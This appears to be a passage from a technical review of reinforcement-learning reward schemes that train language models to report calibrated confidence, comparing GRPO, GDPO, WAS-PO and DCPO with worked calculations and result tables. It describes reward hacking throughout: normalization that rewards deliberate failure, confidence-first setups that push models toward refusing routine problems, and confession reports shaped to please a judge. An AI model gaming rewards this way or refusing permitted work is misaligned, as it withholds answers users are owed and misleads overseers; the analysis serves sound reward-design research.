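GDPO did better than GRPO in every row. Neither improved on the untrained models' AIME accuracy, but both made the AIME responses shorter. The 1.5-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit on 92 percent of AIME responses before training, 11 percent after GRPO and 6.5 percent after GDPO.

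Dropping the division altogether failed in the tool-calling runs, where the model never learned the format. But Damani and colleagues also dropped the division, and their models followed the required format almost perfectly.

Liu and colleagues also found that halving the weight on length had little effect. They had more success giving the length reward only when the answer was right, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy under GDPO from 53.1 to 57.7 percent. This step doesn't suit a confidence score, because a score that counts only for right answers encourages the model to report certainty.

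### How separate normalization changes the weights

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, work out what GDPO optimizes. If one treats the standard deviations as constants, the average update for each prompt follows the gradient of a sum in which each reward is divided by its own standard deviation. For correctness and a score, that sum is

λc/σ_c + kS/σ_S,

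where σ_c and σ_S are the standard deviations of c and S within the group. The weight of the score relative to correctness is therefore k/λ times σ_c/σ_S, and this ratio varies from prompt to prompt.

Neither paper contains the rest of this calculation. Liu and colleagues didn't train with a confidence reward, and there appears to be no published test of GDPO with one.

Suppose the group is large, every answer has the same chance p of being right, and every response reports p. Under the Brier score, a right answer scores −(1 − p)² and a wrong one scores −p². These two values differ by |1 − 2p|, while the two values of c differ by 1, so

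σ_S = |1 − 2p| σ_c.

Separate normalization therefore multiplies the score's relative weight by 1/|1 − 2p|. This factor exceeds 1 for every p strictly between 0 and 1 except ½, where σ_S is zero and the ratio is undefined. So with λ = k, the weight condition fails on every prompt where the factor exceeds 1.

Now suppose that one response in the group is gibberish with a report of 0. It has c = 0 and S = 0, while the group averages are p and −p(1 − p). With λ = k = 1, its advantage before the batch step is

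−p/σ_c + p(1 − p)/(|1 − 2p| σ_c).

This is positive when 1 − p is greater than |1 − 2p|, which is true for every p between 0 and 2/3 except ½. The batch step can't change the sign, because the advantages in each group already average to zero.

At p = 0.1, σ_c is 0.3 and σ_S is 0.24. Being wrong contributes −0.1/0.3 = −0.333 to the failing response's advantage, and the perfect score contributes 0.09/0.24 = 0.375, for a total of 0.042. An honest attempt has an average advantage of 0, so the update favours failing. The table compares this with adding the two rewards first and then normalizing, as GRPO does.

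| Chance p | σ_c | σ_S | Advantage of failing, GRPO | Advantage of failing, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.18 | −0.33 | 0.49 |
| 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.10 | −0.41 | 1.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.10 | −0.61 | 1.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.18 | −0.76 | −0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.24 | −1.50 | −2.62 |

Normalizing the rewards separately can also remove the incentive to answer correctly when attempts are honest and p is below ½. If all the reports in a group are equal and below ½, a wrong answer always has a better Brier score than a right one. As long as the group has at least one right and one wrong answer, the normalized Brier score is exactly the negative of the normalized correctness reward, and the two cancel at equal weights. Every answer then has zero advantage, so training no longer favours right answers on that prompt. This happens even if the group is small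 or the reports are dishonest.

Real reports vary within a group, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. If reports near one half have a standard deviation of 0.1, σ_S is about 0.1 instead of 0, and the score's effective weight is about five times its nominal weight.

A larger nominal weight on correctness narrows the range of p where failing has a positive advantage, but no finite weight eliminates that range. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, gives the Brier term a weight of 1/3 so that a right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. With GDPO and this realistic weight, failing would still have a positive advantage for p between 0.40 and 0.57, except at ½.

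Dividing each reward by its standard deviation over the whole batch gives one ratio for all prompts, but equal weights can still be unsafe. Suppose half the questions have p = 0.9, half have p = 0.4, and reports are honest. Then σ_c is 0.48 and σ_S is 0.20, so the score's weight relative to correctness is 2.4 times its nominal value, and λ must be at least 2.4k. A simpler solution is to add correctness and the score first, then use GDPO to normalize the sum as a single reward alongside format or length.

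### Variants of GDPO

Olaleye and colleagues point out that when rewards rise and fall together, a weighted sum counts their shared variation more than once. Their method, WAS-PO, removes the correlations before adding, which can make training penalize a reward it was meant to encourage. With two rewards weighted a and b, the one with the smaller weight ends up with a negative weight when their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In a mathematics run where the two rewards were nearly identical, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

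The same thing could happen to a confidence score. If nearly every report in a batch is 0.9, the Brier score and correctness are almost perfectly correlated, and WAS-PO would train the model to do badly on the Brier score whenever that term had the smaller weight. The method's benefits are also uncertain. On tool calling with three or four rewards, it reached a higher training reward than GDPO but was no more accurate on new problems.

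Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, argue that GDPO still weights rewards, because conflicting rewards compete within one update. They train a sub-policy for each reward and another that captures failures on any of them, then combine the next-token predictions. On science questions with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, their method scored 62.7 on an overall measure of accuracy and format, compared with 45.0 for GDPO. With Qwen2.5-3B, their method scored 69.3, ordinary GRPO 68.7 and GDPO 68.0, so GDPO doesn't always beat GRPO. A sub-policy trained only on a confidence score would tend to fail deliberately, and the weights used to combine the predictions would have to prevent this.

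### Applying each reward to its own tokens

In Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), the model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The program computes one advantage from correctness and another from the confidence reward, normalizing each within the group. A mask of ones and zeros over the tokens then applies the correctness advantage only to the reasoning and answer, and the confidence advantage only to the stated confidence.

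Withholding the correctness reward from the confidence tokens doesn't change any incentive. Those tokens come after the answer and can't affect whether it is right, so the reward would only add noise to their updates. But the choice of answer affects how well the confidence report scores, so withholding the score from the answer tokens removes an incentive to choose answers that make the report score well, including deliberately wrong ones.

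With the score masked, training pushes the answer tokens to maximize p and the confidence tokens to maximize the expected score for whatever answer precedes them. Training no longer rewards deliberate failure at any λ and k, even with the log score. Because no token receives both advantages, the ratio σ_c/σ_S now affects only how fast each part learns.

Masking doesn't repair a faulty confidence reward. The absolute error that Ma and colleagues use still rewards reporting a median, and dividing by the standard deviation can still distort reports in small groups. The answers and reports also share the model's parameters, so training the reports can unintentionally change the answers.

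A subtler drawback is that the reasoning before the answer is not rewarded for making the report more accurate. Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, and a check would reveal whether the chance is 0.9 or 0.5, each equally likely, without changing the answer. The check improves the expected Brier score from −0.21 to −0.17. A composite reward over the whole response encourages the check, but a masked reward encourages it only if the model checks after giving its answer.

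*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) allows such checks by splitting the response into an answer, an analysis of confidence and a final value. Rewards for correctness and format train the answer, and a squared-error reward trains the analysis. The final value is trained by regression, using the exact derivative of the calibration loss, so its training doesn't depend on the model happening to sample a good number.

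*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) finds the relevant tokens automatically, using extra passes through the model to estimate which tokens determine each reward. In a task of writing database queries, 80 percent of a reward's measured relevance fell on 26 to 29 percent of the tokens. With a confidence score, a method that follows relevance could send part of the score's advantage back to the answer tokens, because the answer helps determine the score.

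Masking also requires a confidence report with its own tokens. The method in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) has no such tokens, because it measures confidence by how much sampled answers agree. In the paper's example, no two answers agree and only one is right. Every answer therefore has an agreement rate of zero, which is a good forecast only for the wrong ones, so the right answer gets the lowest calibration reward. Training on that reward alone would make the right answer less likely. Adding a correctness reward of 1 fixes this as long as the calibration reward has a weight below 1.

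OpenAI's work on "confessions" (December 2025) applies the same separation to a written report. After the model answers, OpenAI asks it to report whether it followed its instructions. The reward for this confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A program can check a probability report against the answer key, but a person or another model has to judge whether a confession is honest. The model may therefore learn to write what the judge finds convincing.

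### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues justify masking with a proposition about gradients. For a given prompt, let p̄ be the share of right answers and q̄ the average report. They compare the direction that increases p̄ with the direction that reduces a calibration loss ℓ(q̄, p̄), using a measure of distance based on how much a step changes the model's output probabilities. The inner product of the two directions, which is negative when they conflict, is

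−(∂ℓ/∂q̄) × Cov(c, q).

If the model is overconfident, the loss rises with q̄, so the derivative is positive. If right answers also tend to have higher reports than wrong ones, the covariance is positive too. The directions then conflict because lowering the average report makes confident responses rarer, and confident responses are more often right.

The proof treats the target p̄ as fixed when differentiating the calibration loss, even though p̄ changes as the model improves. The result depends on this assumption. Suppose half the answers are right, with an average report of 0.9 on right answers and 0.8 on wrong ones. The overall average report is 0.85, which is 0.35 above the target of 0.5. If training raises the share of right answers to 60 percent, the average report rises to 0.86, but the gap shrinks to 0.26 because the target rises to 0.6. Measured against the old target, the gap would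 seem to grow to 0.36.

For the loss (q̄ − p̄)², letting the target move changes the inner product to

2(q̄ − p̄) × p̄(1 − p̄) × (1 − d),

where d is the average report on right answers minus the average report on wrong ones. Since d can't exceed 1, this is never negative for an overconfident model. Raising accuracy then helps to close the gap.

The Brier score also contains the term −p(1 − p), which favours lower accuracy when p is below one half. The weight condition ensures that the correctness reward outweighs this term when reports are honest. The two rewards can still conflict during training, even though they share an optimum. An overconfident model can earn more from a worse answer whose probability it reports honestly than from a better answer whose probability it overstates, and so learn to prefer the worse answer for a while.

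Ma and colleagues also point out that gradient size fluctuated more under Damani and colleagues' combined reward than under DCPO. However, the fluctuations were also large in a version of DCPO that kept the masks but used each response's own outcome as the target. This suggests that the noisy target caused the fluctuations, not the sharing of tokens.

Damani and colleagues suggest that the correctness and Brier rewards may reinforce each other during joint training rather than conflict. Both rewards rose smoothly in their main run. For comparison, they took the model already trained for correctness and applied the Brier score only to the analysis and confidence tokens. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.0 percent, as good as with joint training, but its expected calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.03 for joint training.

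The larger difference was in AUROC, which was 0.53 for the masked version and 0.69 for joint training. The masked version had learned roughly how often it was right overall, but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The two versions also started from different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking. Damani and colleagues note that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point.

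### The cost in accuracy

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, which reduced its average calibration error on five mathematics sets from 0.435 to 0.128. Its accuracy after training was 60.8 percent, 4.3 points higher than with the combined reward of Damani and colleagues. The table lists these results with the other direct comparisons. "Combined" means both rewards act on the whole response, and "masked" means each acts on its own part.

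| Study, model and test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, combined | Accuracy, masked | ECE, combined | ECE, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 62.0% | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Ma, Qwen3-8B, five mathematics sets | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Ma, Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench v5 | 32.0% | 26.7% | 31.4% | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Ma, Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 36.3% | 28.8% | 36.5% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
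| Li, Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | – | 52.8% | 49.9% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Li, Qwen2.5-7B, code | – | 77.4% | 77.5% | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The last two rows come from Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, whose model states its confidence first.

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, masking improved accuracy over the combined reward but barely changed calibration. Part of the combined reward's apparent loss of accuracy comes from the choice of baseline, though. The model trained only for correctness scored 60.4 percent when the prompt didn't ask for its confidence and 57.4 percent when it did. The model trained with the combined reward scored 56.5 percent, less than a point below the second figure.

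The masks also don't account for the whole 4.3 points. DCPO reached 58.7 percent when the target was each response's own outcome, which is closer to the combined reward. The other 2.1 points appeared when Ma and colleagues mixed the group's average correctness into the target. If the two parts were perfectly isolated, changing the target for reports would not affect accuracy, so this improvement reflects either the shared parameters or chance.

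The accuracy gap between masked and combined rewards was largest on hard problems. Qwen3-8B scored 90.2 percent on MATH-500 with either method, but on AIME 2024 it scored 41.6 percent with masking and 32.8 percent without. The Llama model, for which MATH was difficult, scored almost 8 points lower with the combined reward. One possible reason is that equal weights give a weak incentive for effort, since an honest answer earns p² on average instead of p. Masking restores the full correctness reward on the answer tokens. Doubling λ would also strengthen the incentive, as it did for Chandak and colleagues, but none of these studies compares that simpler change with masking.

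The comparison by Li, Wu and colleagues is cleaner in one respect, because both versions used the same squared-error reward with the group's average correctness as the target. Masking lowered accuracy on mathematics by about 3 points and made almost no difference elsewhere. On code, which the model hadn't trained on, it raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.74. The group target may explain why the combined reward did no harm here, since a response's answer has little effect on its own score.

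### When the report comes before the answer

Stating the confidence first lets a program send a hard question elsewhere before the model generates an answer. The model of Li, Wu and colleagues gave its confidence within about 10 tokens, whereas a model trained with the reward of Damani and colleagues needed about 840 on mathematics. However, a confidence stated first estimates the model's chance of success on the question, not the chance that a particular answer is right.

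Reversing the order can also reward deliberate failure again, because the model's report can now influence the answer that follows it. Suppose the model usually tries after writing 0.7, and is then right 70 percent of the time, but usually refuses after writing 0. If the target is the response's own outcome, a report of 0.7 followed by an attempt has an expected Brier score of −0.21, while a report of 0 followed by a refusal scores a perfect 0. Training therefore pushes the confidence tokens toward 0, which makes refusals more common even though the score is never applied to the answer tokens.

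The correctness reward offers only partial protection. It applies to the answer tokens, so it can teach the model to attempt an answer even after reporting 0, provided that training samples some attempts after that report. But it doesn't discourage the model from making the report that leads to refusal.

Using the group's average correctness as the target helps, because a single refusal lowers it only slightly. In a group of eight where the other seven answers are right 70 percent of the time, refusing with a report of 0 scores about −0.40 on average, while an honest attempt scores about −0.03. If the whole group refuses, however, every report of 0 gets a perfect score again, so the score provides no incentive to resume answering.

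Li, Wu and colleagues saw this kind of collapse when they trained first for correctness and then only for confidence. Responses became much shorter while the confidence reward rose. On one routine problem about parallel vectors, the model output a confidence of 0.003 and a request for more context. When they trained both parts together, with separate advantages, the model kept producing answers. The continuing correctness reward evidently helped, even though it acted only on the answer tokens.

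A developer can close the route more directly by also applying the correctness reward to the confidence tokens, while still withholding the score from the answer tokens. The reward for an early report then covers everything the report influences. In the example with λ = k = 1, reporting 0.7 and trying earns 0.49 on average, while reporting 0 and refusing earns 0. The weights must then satisfy the weight condition again, because otherwise reports that lead to refusal could earn more reward on hard questions.
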